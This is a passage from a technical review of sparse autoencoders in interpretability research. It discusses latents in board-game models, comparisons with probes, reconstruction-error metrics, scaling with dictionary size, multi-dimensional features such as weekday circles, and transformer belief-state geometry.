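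The share of unexplained latents may also be too low. Zhang reports that for 20.0% of SAE latents, neither a tree nor a random forest (a combination of many trees) reached an F1 of 0.90. The share was 13.1% for transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to replace the model's MLPs. But his comparison implies that single trees passed 0.90 for about 72% of SAE latents, while the results in the table come to only 50%. The thesis doesn't explain the difference.

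An SAE can also have a perfect explanation rate and recover very little of the board, for instance if it has a hundred latents that all detect whether the same corner is empty. The 617 latents tested in layer 0 had only 312 different rules, so duplicates are common. Conversely, an SAE could recover the whole board with an explanation rate of only 7%, if it had one perfect latent for each of the 72 possible facts about whose disc is on a square of the 6×6 board and 928 other latents that no one understands.

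Zhang trained his SAEs to preserve the next prediction rather than the activation, so they may have dropped information about squares that don't affect which next moves are legal. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) classes representations of such squares as useless for the next prediction, though a model may still store them for use at later positions. After the last layer, the activation is used only to compute the next prediction, so keeping these representations there wouldn't help an SAE preserve it. Zhang trained board probes only on $x$, so we don't know whether information about these squares remains in $f$ or $\hat{x}$.

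His interventions give some evidence that facts are spread over many latents. To remove the opponent's disc from one central square, he set to zero ten SAE latents in layer 4 whose rules all involve that disc. The probability of moves that would be legal only if the disc were not the opponent's rose from 20.0% to 34.1%, while zeroing unrelated latents left it at 20.4%. The starting value is surprisingly high, because these moves were illegal and the model's top predictions are nearly always legal. A second test on another central square gave a cleaner result, with the probability rising from 1.1% to 21.8%.

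A single latent was enough for a simpler fact, that nobody has played on square 16. Zeroing this layer 2 latent cut the probability of playing there by more than 90% at all 14 steps where the move was legal. All these tests come from one game, so they show that these latents can affect the predictions but not how many latents a typical square needs. Zeroing latents for "theirs" also doesn't add "mine", which may explain why the effects on disc ownership were only partial.

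### Comparing latents with probes

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* compares SAEs with probes on an 8×8 Othello model but doesn't score them on the same scale. The researchers took the 50 best SAE latents from each of ten training runs, kept those with an AUROC above 0.7, and counted which squares they detected. For the probes, they counted the MLP neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe direction for each square. The SAE map has clearer patterns, such as edges and corners in the first layer. But the probe map describes individual neurons more than it describes the probe, so the contrast is weak evidence that SAEs separate features better.

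The researchers also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which no later move can flip. One latent had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.95 for six squares along the same edge. It might represent stability, or it might respond to the edge filling up, because stable discs become more common as the game goes on. The results differed between two training runs, and the researchers suggest that stability may be a mixture of simpler edge and corner patterns. If so, a latent can appear to detect a concept that the SAE represents only in parts.

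Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they took the $k$ latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes, which mostly used $k = 16$ or 128, against five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

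With plenty of balanced training data, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each task. This was an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes as options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. Probes improved when they used more latents, which suggests that many of the concepts are spread over several latents. At 128 latents, SAE probes still did worse than probes on raw activations, which could be because the SAE lost information or because the information is spread even more widely. Kantamneni and colleagues mention another group that got better results from probing all the latents at once than from probing raw activations, but that group used several tokens per text for the SAE and only one for the raw activations.

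They also found that too narrow a test can make a latent look like a complete detector. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. Like the chess latents that depend on the plus sign for check, it detects something narrower than its label. A probe on raw activations also lost accuracy on changed data, but usually less than the latents did.

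A panel of three language models judged that a quarter of the labels in a test of grammatical sentences were wrong. On the mislabeled sentences, a single latent did better than a probe on 128 latents, which did better than a probe on raw activations. A probe can learn the mistakes in its labels, but the SAE is trained without labels. A latent has no such advantage in board games, where a program computes the labels exactly.

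### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published probes on $f$, $\hat{x}$ and the reconstruction error alongside a probe on $x$ for a game model. Kantamneni and colleagues proposed probing game models through their latents as future work. The materials for this comparison exist, since Karvonen and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both used probes and SAEs on the same kind of activations.

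For Othello, existing scores show that little board information can be lost. The board reconstruction rule uses only $f$ and scores 0.95, so a good classifier could score at least that well from the latents, compared with 0.99 for the probe on $x$. Most of the much larger shortfall in coverage must therefore come from facts being spread over several latents. More could be lost for chess pieces, where the reconstruction score is 0.85 or 0.67, depending on which published figure is right.

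It is too loose to be useful for "could give check". A researcher could test whether the information is lost or spread out by training probes on all of $f$ and on 1, 10 and 100 latents, with the same games and labels as the probe on $x$. If the probe on all of $f$ also reached about 0.93, the SAE would have kept the information, and the smaller probes would show how widely it was spread. If the score stayed near 0.3 even with ample training data and a nonlinear probe, the SAE would have discarded most of the information, and a probe on the reconstruction error should find it.

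## What the reconstruction error contains

When a model is trained on a board game, researchers can probe the SAE's reconstruction error for missing facts about the board. In a language model, they usually don't know which properties to probe for, but they can still measure how large the error is and how much it harms the model's predictions. Both measurements give percentages that are easy to mistake for the share of the model's knowledge that the SAE has captured.

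### Variance explained

The size of the error only means something relative to how much the activations vary. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write the usual measure as

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

where Var adds up the variances of all the dimensions. An SAE that always returns the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The shortfall from 1 is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU.

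This score is a weighted average. Divide the activation space into perpendicular parts, and let part $j$ carry a share $s_j$ of the total variance, of which the SAE explains a fraction $v_j$. Then

$$\text{variance explained} = \sum_j s_j v_j$$

Suppose the directions for the Othello board carry 5% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs everything else perfectly but loses the whole board would score 0.95. One square carries about 0.08% of the variance, so losing it would hardly change the score. An SAE that reconstructed the board perfectly and nothing else would score 0.05.

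*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) documents an extreme case of uneven weights. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, nearly all the variance lies along a single direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost exactly. They explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the dominant direction carries a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE makes almost no error along it, then

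$$\text{FVU outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{total FVU}}{1 - w}$$

The paper reports a ratio between the two of about 890 for Qwen, so everything outside the dominant direction carries about 0.11% of the variance. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12 to 33% of this remainder unexplained. They explained more of it than principal component analysis with 64 components, so the sparse dictionaries had captured some structure there.

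*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports a related problem when comparing models of different sizes. At a fixed sparsity, larger models had higher activation variance, which made the reconstructions look better even though the models' predictions suffered more. The log covers a small set of experiments, mostly on middle layers, and its author doesn't claim a general law.

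### Loss recovered

Loss recovered judges the reconstruction by the model's predictions instead. If $L(x)$ is the normal loss, $L(\hat{x})$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L(0)$ the loss with the activation set to zero, its general formula is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\hat{x}) - L(x)}{L(0) - L(x)}$$

With a normal loss of 2.0, a loss of 6.0 after zeroing and a loss of 2.2 with the SAE, this gives

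$$1 - \frac{2.2 - 2.0}{6.0 - 2.0} = 0.95$$

The 95% score depends as much on the baseline loss of 6.0 as on the SAE. If researchers instead replace the activation with its average over many texts, the loss might rise only to 4.0, and the same SAE would recover 90%. With the baseline of 12.0 in the earlier example, it recovered 98%. The SAE raises the model's loss by 0.2 in all three cases.

Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to compare with a model trained on less compute, as Bushnaq does. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on the zeroing scale, but by their preferred measure it reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

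To convert a loss into compute, one needs a curve that relates the two. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Suppose that the model's loss of 2.0 consists of $E = 1.2$ and a reducible part of 0.8. The SAE raises the reducible part to 1.0. The equivalent share of compute is then

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{1.0}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

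which is about 11% for $\alpha = 0.1$ but only about 1% for $\alpha = 0.05$. The answer therefore depends heavily on the curve.

The 10% figure for GPT-4 doesn't mean that the SAE captured a tenth of what the model represents, because two models can have the same average loss and fail on different texts. Rare failures also have little effect on an average. Suppose en passant is legal in one chess position out of 1,000, and an SAE that loses all information about it raises the loss by 1.0 in those positions. The average loss then rises by only 0.001, and loss recovered falls by only 0.025 percentage points on the scale from 2.0 to 6.0.

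The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have used "dark matter" for several different quantities. It reports them separately because a share of variance and a change in predictions do not estimate the same unexplained fraction.

### Errors compared with random changes

In GPT-2, the TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues raised the loss less than other SAE designs with the same reconstruction error and L0. The direction of the error must therefore matter as well as its size.

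Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared SAE errors with random ones. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, then with random points at exactly the same distance from the original activation. He measured the harm by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's normal probability for the next token $t$ and $q(t)$ is its probability after the replacement. The loss considers only the token that actually comes next. If that token keeps its probability while the model's other predictions change completely, the loss stays the same but the KL divergence rises.

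Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions of the residual stream caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not cause this gap, since changing only the activation's length to match the reconstruction's had almost no effect. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it doesn't require errors to build up over a text. For many tokens, the reconstruction caused about as much divergence as a random point, while for others it caused far more. For SAEs trained on attention layer outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

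Gurnee took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors, though he also listed a less interesting explanation, that the model uses only some of the dimensions in its activation space. If it used 500 of 1,000 dimensions, a random change would have, on average, half its squared length in dimensions that don't matter. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change's length, so an error of the same length confined to the 500 useful dimensions would increase KL divergence about twice as much. That would be enough to explain most of the smaller ratios in his results.

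Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this idea with more realistic random changes. Heimersheim and a colleague had earlier moved an activation $x$ towards another activation $x'$, along $x' - x$. This also subtracts the original activation, which is harmful in itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved $x$ along the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$. This change follows the directions in which activations normally vary, without deliberately removing the original activation.

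Most of the gap closed with this baseline. At layer 6, reconstructions and random changes of equal size were almost equally harmful, but the comparison varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect "disappears", which slightly overstates this result.

The better baseline makes Gurnee's finding less mysterious, but the errors are still harmful. An SAE error does about as much damage as adding the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the same length, so much of the error must lie in directions that the model uses.

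If an SAE has learned directions that the model uses, even small errors in the strength of its latents would fall along those directions and could do more harm than random changes. Lee and Heimersheim found partial support for this. Moving an activation along a latent's direction changed the model's predictions more than moving it in a fully random direction. Compared with the more realistic baseline, the effect could be larger or smaller, and it was larger for SAEs with a lower L0.

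The combination of latents seems to matter too. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding up latents. Real activations usually have a plateau around them, a region where small changes barely affect the model's output. The artificial activations had no such plateaus, even when their latents had realistic statistics and geometry.

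### What a linear map can predict

Engels and colleagues studied the contents of the error rather than its effects. They used 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma SAEs were JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection, and the Llama SAEs were TopK SAEs from a similar collection, Llama Scope. They ran 300 texts through the language models and ignored the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

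They first tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear map. If the SAE has simply never learned a direction $h$, then the error contains the activation's whole component along $h$:

$$x - \hat{x} = h\,(h \cdot x)$$

This is a linear function of $x$, so the map can predict it perfectly. Suppose instead that the SAE has learned $h$, but the latent switches off whenever the strength of $h$ is below 1. A strength of 0.6 then produces an error of 0.6, while strengths of 0 and 1.4 produce no error. No linear function fits all three cases. Missing directions should therefore produce linear error, while mistakes the SAE makes with directions it has learned should produce nonlinear error.

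According to the paper's abstract, a linear map predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). In the detailed results, however, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, with lower values for wider SAEs and for SAEs with a higher L0. A linear probe for the squared norm explained 70% to 95% of its variance. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the map did more than correct this shrinkage. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, whereas correcting shrinkage alone would have made them point in the same direction.

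It may seem odd that a linear probe can predict a squared length. But suppose that a vector $e$ is a sum of perpendicular directions $y_i$, each of which is either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the directions present. A probe with weights $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ gives exactly the same number:

$$a \cdot e = \sum_{i \text{ present}} s_i^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2$$

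The prediction is only approximate if the strengths vary or the directions overlap. Engels and colleagues therefore treat a predictable norm as a sign that a vector is a sparse sum of features.

Their explanation divides the error into three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{unlearned features} + \text{dense structure} + \text{introduced error}$$

Dense structure is anything in the activation that a few directions can't describe, such as noise. Introduced error is error the SAE adds when it gives a latent the wrong direction or strength. On this account, the linear part of the error is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

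A test of the method used an SAE's outputs as artificial activations, because every direction in them was known. These outputs were passed back through the SAE, with some latents removed and noise added before or after the pass. The method's estimates correlated closely with both kinds of noise, at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it relies on real features being arranged much like an SAE's latents.

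### Does the nonlinear error hide more features?

Engels and colleagues ran three tests of whether the two parts of the error differ. First, they tried to predict the squared norm of each part from the activation. The nonlinear part's norm was harder to predict, which suggests that this part contains fewer unlearned features.

The second test used one SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error. A language model's descriptions of the latents were also about five percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on the linear error. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one original SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained 41% of its variance,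 so the nonlinear error has plenty of structure. Some of that structure may be the original SAE's own dictionary directions, since getting a latent's strength wrong leaves an error along its direction.

Third, they added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the extra loss disappeared. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps reduced it slightly more than expected. The nonlinear error therefore matters for the model's predictions, but this doesn't show that it contains features. If the SAE introduced a mistake that harmed the predictions, adding back the nonlinear error would undo the mistake and also reduce the loss.

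They then tried to reduce the nonlinear error in two ways. The first kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search that picks latents step by step to reduce the error, using as many as the original encoder did. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The nonlinear error may therefore come mainly from the dictionary or the limit on active latents rather than from the encoder, unless the search makes mistakes similar to the encoder's.

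The other method used SAEs for the earlier components that add up to the residual stream at layer 20. These SAEs' reconstructions predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is less impressive because Engels and colleagues computed the nonlinear error partly from that reconstruction.

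In the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error but not the nonlinear part. The researchers' fitted scaling curve also predicts that some linear error would remain in very large SAEs. They don't know what causes the nonlinear error or the remaining linear error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out that the presence of a constant term in such a curve doesn't show what causes it.

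### Features too weak for a latent

Some of the linear error could consist of features that would not lower an SAE's training loss if it learned them. With $\lambda = 1$, shrinkage lowers a latent's activation by 0.5, so no latent activates for a feature of strength 0.4, however often the feature occurs. A penalty on L0 has a similar threshold, since an active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss but reduces the reconstruction term by at most the square of the feature's strength. The loss does not depend on what the feature does in the model, so a weakly represented fact can affect many predictions and still end up in the error.

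A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post about Gemma 2 2B, suggests that the errors may contain weak features that are spread over several dimensions. Such a feature would need several latents and improve the reconstruction very little. The post also considers whether the errors contain intermediate steps of a computation that spans several layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that this alone wouldn't force an SAE to make an error at any single layer. An SAE can learn the intermediate steps if they are sparse and strong enough.

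The same reasoning applies to game models. If an SAE has no latents for the disc on c4, the missing component should appear as linear error. If it has latents for combinations that include c4 but they activate at the wrong strength, more of the error should be nonlinear.

The SAE may preserve c4 even when a probe can read it from the error. For example, if the reconstruction is exactly $0.9x$, the error is $0.1x$. A probe can then read the whole board from the error, and a linear map can predict the error perfectly from $x$. But the reconstruction also contains the whole board and explains 99% of the variance. Researchers therefore need to probe the latents and the reconstruction as well as the error.

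### Training on one domain

An SAE with a limited number of latents has to leave something out, and one trained on all kinds of text may leave out most specialist knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared their SAEs with those from Gemma Scope.

The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance at every L0 tested and recovered more of the loss. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison mostly track common words, such as "often" and "get". These examples make it plausible that narrower training data lets an SAE learn more specific features.

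The size of the advantage is less certain. Training used 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, so little unseen text remained for testing. The largest dictionary had more than a million latents, which makes it easier to fit details of the training data. The medical texts also shared a fixed format, which is simpler to learn than the varied text a general SAE has to handle.

O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the error analysis of Engels and colleagues. A linear map predicted less of the error in the medical SAEs, as expected if these had learned directions that the general SAEs missed. But the nonlinear FVU was higher. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, which is only partly right. Nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's total variance, not of the error, so a higher value means that the nonlinear error was larger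 relative to the activations.

Both findings can hold at once. For example, if a general SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts 70% of this error, its nonlinear FVU is 9%. If a medical SAE leaves only 12% unexplained and the map predicts 20% of that, its nonlinear FVU is 9.6%. The medical SAE's total error is less than half the general SAE's, but its nonlinear error is slightly larger. This would fit the account of Engels and colleagues if the medical SAE learned more features but made more mistakes combining them.

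O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a domain requires. Their measurements can't establish this, because a required feature may carry very little variance. Results from chess also give a reason to doubt it. Othello and chess SAEs train only on one narrow domain, with far less to represent than medicine, yet the chess SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues recovered "could give check" poorly, although a linear probe could read it from the same layer.

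## Whether larger or better-trained autoencoders close the gap

If SAEs miss parts of the board because they are too small or badly trained, larger and better ones should close the gap. Karvonen and colleagues compared only two dictionary sizes, 4,096 and 8,192 latents, too few to show where the trend leads. SAEs for language models cover a much wider range of sizes, up to millions of latents.

### Returns to size

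Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped falling. They then fitted a single formula to the results, in which $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ the number active on each input:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\log k - 0.017\log n - 0.042 \log k \log n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \log k}$$

$L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained. For $k = 32$ the formula reduces to

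$$L = 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

and the table gives the error it predicts for some other cases.

| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The part of the error that depends on the autoencoder's size shrinks slowly. Halving it takes about 71 times as many latents when 32 are active, and 23 times as many when 128 are active. The other part doesn't depend on size and falls only a little as more latents become active. Halving it would take about 3,500 times as many active latents, far outside the range where the formula applies.

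The constant is an extrapolation, since even the largest SAE's error is well above it. Including it improved the fit substantially, but a curve that flattens very gradually could look much the same over the sizes tested. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted SAEs for embeddings of scientific abstracts without a constant. With 16 active latents, the error was $0.61\,n^{-0.12}$ for astronomy and $0.67\,n^{-0.13}$ for computer science. Under these formulas, the error would approach zero as $n$ grows, but halving it would take 200 to 300 times as many latents.

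Nor is the constant the share of features that an SAE can never find, because some of it may be random noise.

Compute is a more practical limit. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings*, the error fell with training compute $C$ as $C^{-0.11}$ for 16 active latents and $C^{-0.16}$ for 64, so halving the error takes about 550 times the compute with 16 and 76 times with 64. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE with $n$ latents on GPT-4 grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$. Compute per token also grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so an SAE with 71 times as many latents would need more than 1,000 times the compute. Larger language models also need larger SAEs to reach the same error. More efficient designs help somewhat. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) forced most decoder entries to zero, which left 293 times fewer learned decoder values,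 and still reached 84% of an ordinary SAE's score on the loss-recovered metric.

Larger SAEs and better training have already recovered some of what small or early SAEs missed. Many latents in large SAEs used to die during training, meaning that they stopped activating. In an SAE that Anthropic researchers trained with 34 million latents, only 12 million were live. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but with them, only 7% died in a 16-million-latent SAE. They also tested how well a single latent could solve each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment, and larger SAEs generally did better.

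### Rare features

Slow returns are what one would expect if a model represents a great many rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why with a simple model. Suppose that feature $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of inputs, always with strength 1. Without a latent for it, the SAE has a loss of 1 whenever the feature is present. With one, it reconstructs the feature perfectly and pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The latent therefore saves

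$$p_i\,(1 - \lambda)$$

on average, and the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most common features. If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from the features still missing falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving it takes four times as many latents. Michaud and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers had found SAEs learning concepts in roughly this order, the commonest first.

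This explanation, that a missing feature just needs a larger dictionary, is more plausible for a language model, which may represent millions of people, places and technical terms, than for a chess model. The SAE recovers en passant far better than a possible check, even though en passant is much rarer. A dictionary of 8,192 latents also has more than ten latents for each of the 768 facts about which piece is on which square. Something other than rarity must therefore determine which features the latents represent.

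### Features with more than one dimension

The argument from rarity assumes that one latent is enough for each feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that need more than one. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if it splits into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and a dog in a text usually has only one breed. A feature that can't be split either way is irreducible.

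To find such features, the researchers grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order in one group, and months and the years of the twentieth century did the same in others. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

Mistral uses the weekday circle to add days. The researchers gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and it completed 31 correctly. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

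The SAE had captured the plane, although no single latent corresponded to it. Interventions at layer 8 worked only slightly less well when the researchers located the circle with the group of latents instead of a probe (average effect −2.01 versus −2.58, where lower is better). At layer 6, the plane from the SAE still worked (−2.32), while the probe trained on layer 8 had almost no effect (0.03). A score for the best single latent would have missed this feature, even though the dictionary captured it more robustly than the probe did.

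### How a circle uses up latents

A circle spans only two dimensions, so four latents are enough to reconstruct it: one for each direction along two axes, since latents can't be negative. But the sparsity penalty favours more. Place $m$ latents at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and reconstruct each point exactly from the two nearest. The average sum of their activations is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/m)}{\pi/m}$$

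The penalty is 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. Reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, but the penalty falls because points lie closer to some latent's direction when there are more latents. Michaud and colleagues saw the same small gains when they trained SAEs of these sizes on a circle, and call this tiling.

An SAE can use added latents to refine the circle or to learn rare features. Suppose that the circle is present in 10% of inputs and $\lambda = 0.1$. Going from 8 to 24 latents on the circle lowers the average loss by about 0.0005, or 0.00003 per added latent. A latent for a new feature of frequency $p$ would lower it by $0.9p$. Refining the circle therefore lowers the loss more than learning any feature that occurs in fewer than about one input in 29,000.

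For the general case, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. In the best allocation, one more latent saves the same amount wherever it goes, so

$$p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}, \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

What happens in large dictionaries depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is larger:

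- If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents.
- If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because most new latents go to features that the SAE has already found.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only 25 times as many features. A single badly shaped feature can cause a shortfall like this. In a simulation where the most common feature had a small $\beta$ and every other feature needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

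Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this position, but their experiments give a good reason to doubt it. Their SAEs tiled hollow spheres with thousands of latents, but when the feature's strength also varied, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. This is likely because a latent switches on above a fixed threshold. If a latent with a threshold of 0.9 covers 26° on each side of its direction at strength 1, it covers 63° at strength 2 and is never active at strength 0.5, so it can't mark out the same narrow sector at every strength. The weekday circle in GPT-2 also varies in strength, so Engels and colleagues describe it as closer to a cone.

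The estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are too rough to show which case SAEs are in. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the measured $\beta$ was about 0.05. Michaud and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ might lie between 0.07 and 0.34, by analogy with how the loss of language models falls with size, which would put SAEs in the bad case. They also ranked the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate, and found that frequency falls as rank to the power −0.57 to −0.74. They take this to mean an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model, frequency falls as rank to the power $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured exponents would make $\alpha$ negative and put SAEs in the harmless case. Neither value inferred from the latents deserves much weight, since latents need not correspond to features.

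Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with almost identical directions. In an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful share of latents had a near-duplicate, though these may have been plain copies. The Gemma Scope SAEs had few such pairs, and in the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, one latent in every pair was dead.

### A ring or seven points

Whether many latents for the weekdays are wasteful depends on whether the model uses the whole circle. Engels and colleagues thought it might, because "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's representation of Monday towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this further, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

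Moving the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 changed the later layers and the predictions only slightly near each weekday but much more in between. Different clock times shifted a weekday by at most 6.3° along the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Moving the activation partway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In natural text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

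If Gupta and colleagues are right, an SAE with one latent per weekday describes this feature correctly, and adding more latents would improve it very little. The separate latents still wouldn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. An Othello square is a similar but simpler case. Its three states ("mine", "theirs" and "empty") lie in a plane, with no continuous curve between them that an SAE would have to cover.

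Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more continuity in the same language model. As they moved activations from Wednesday towards Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The two findings may be compatible, because Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they intervened close to the output. Evidence from late layers may reflect how the model turns its representation of the day into an answer more than the representation itself.

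Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two clean ways of capturing a curved feature. A small fixed group of latents can span the space that contains it, or many latents can each cover one piece. They find that real SAEs mix the two, which they call dilution. In a test on artificial data with 512 latents, the SAE captured the known shapes best with about four latents active. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of latents shared each shape, and when more were active, many redundant latents responded to every point. In Gao and colleagues' formula, reconstruction error falls as more latents are allowed to be active, so an SAE can reconstruct activations better while its latents become harder to interpret.

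Bhalla and colleagues could still recover the shapes from the latents. They grouped latents by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude each other, and the groups matched the shapes used to generate the data. For features of this kind, finding a better way to read the existing dictionary may help more than training a larger dictionary.

### A continuous state with a known answer

A game board consists of yes-or-no facts, so it can't show how well SAEs recover something continuous. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, provide a case where the true state is both known and continuous. They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which emit a token each time they move between hidden states. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the hidden state but can assign a probability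 to each one. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief as a row of probabilities, the belief after token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving from each state to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its hidden state is the position in this cycle. Before seeing any token, the observer gives each position a probability of 1/3. After a 1, the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The chance of another 0 is then 1/2, as it was at the start, although the observer now knows more about the hidden state. An SAE trained only to preserve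 the next-token prediction could fail to distinguish these two situations.

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states. Every belief about which state the process is in is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear regression from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the true beliefs reproduced this fractal, even when they fitted it on only 20% of the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

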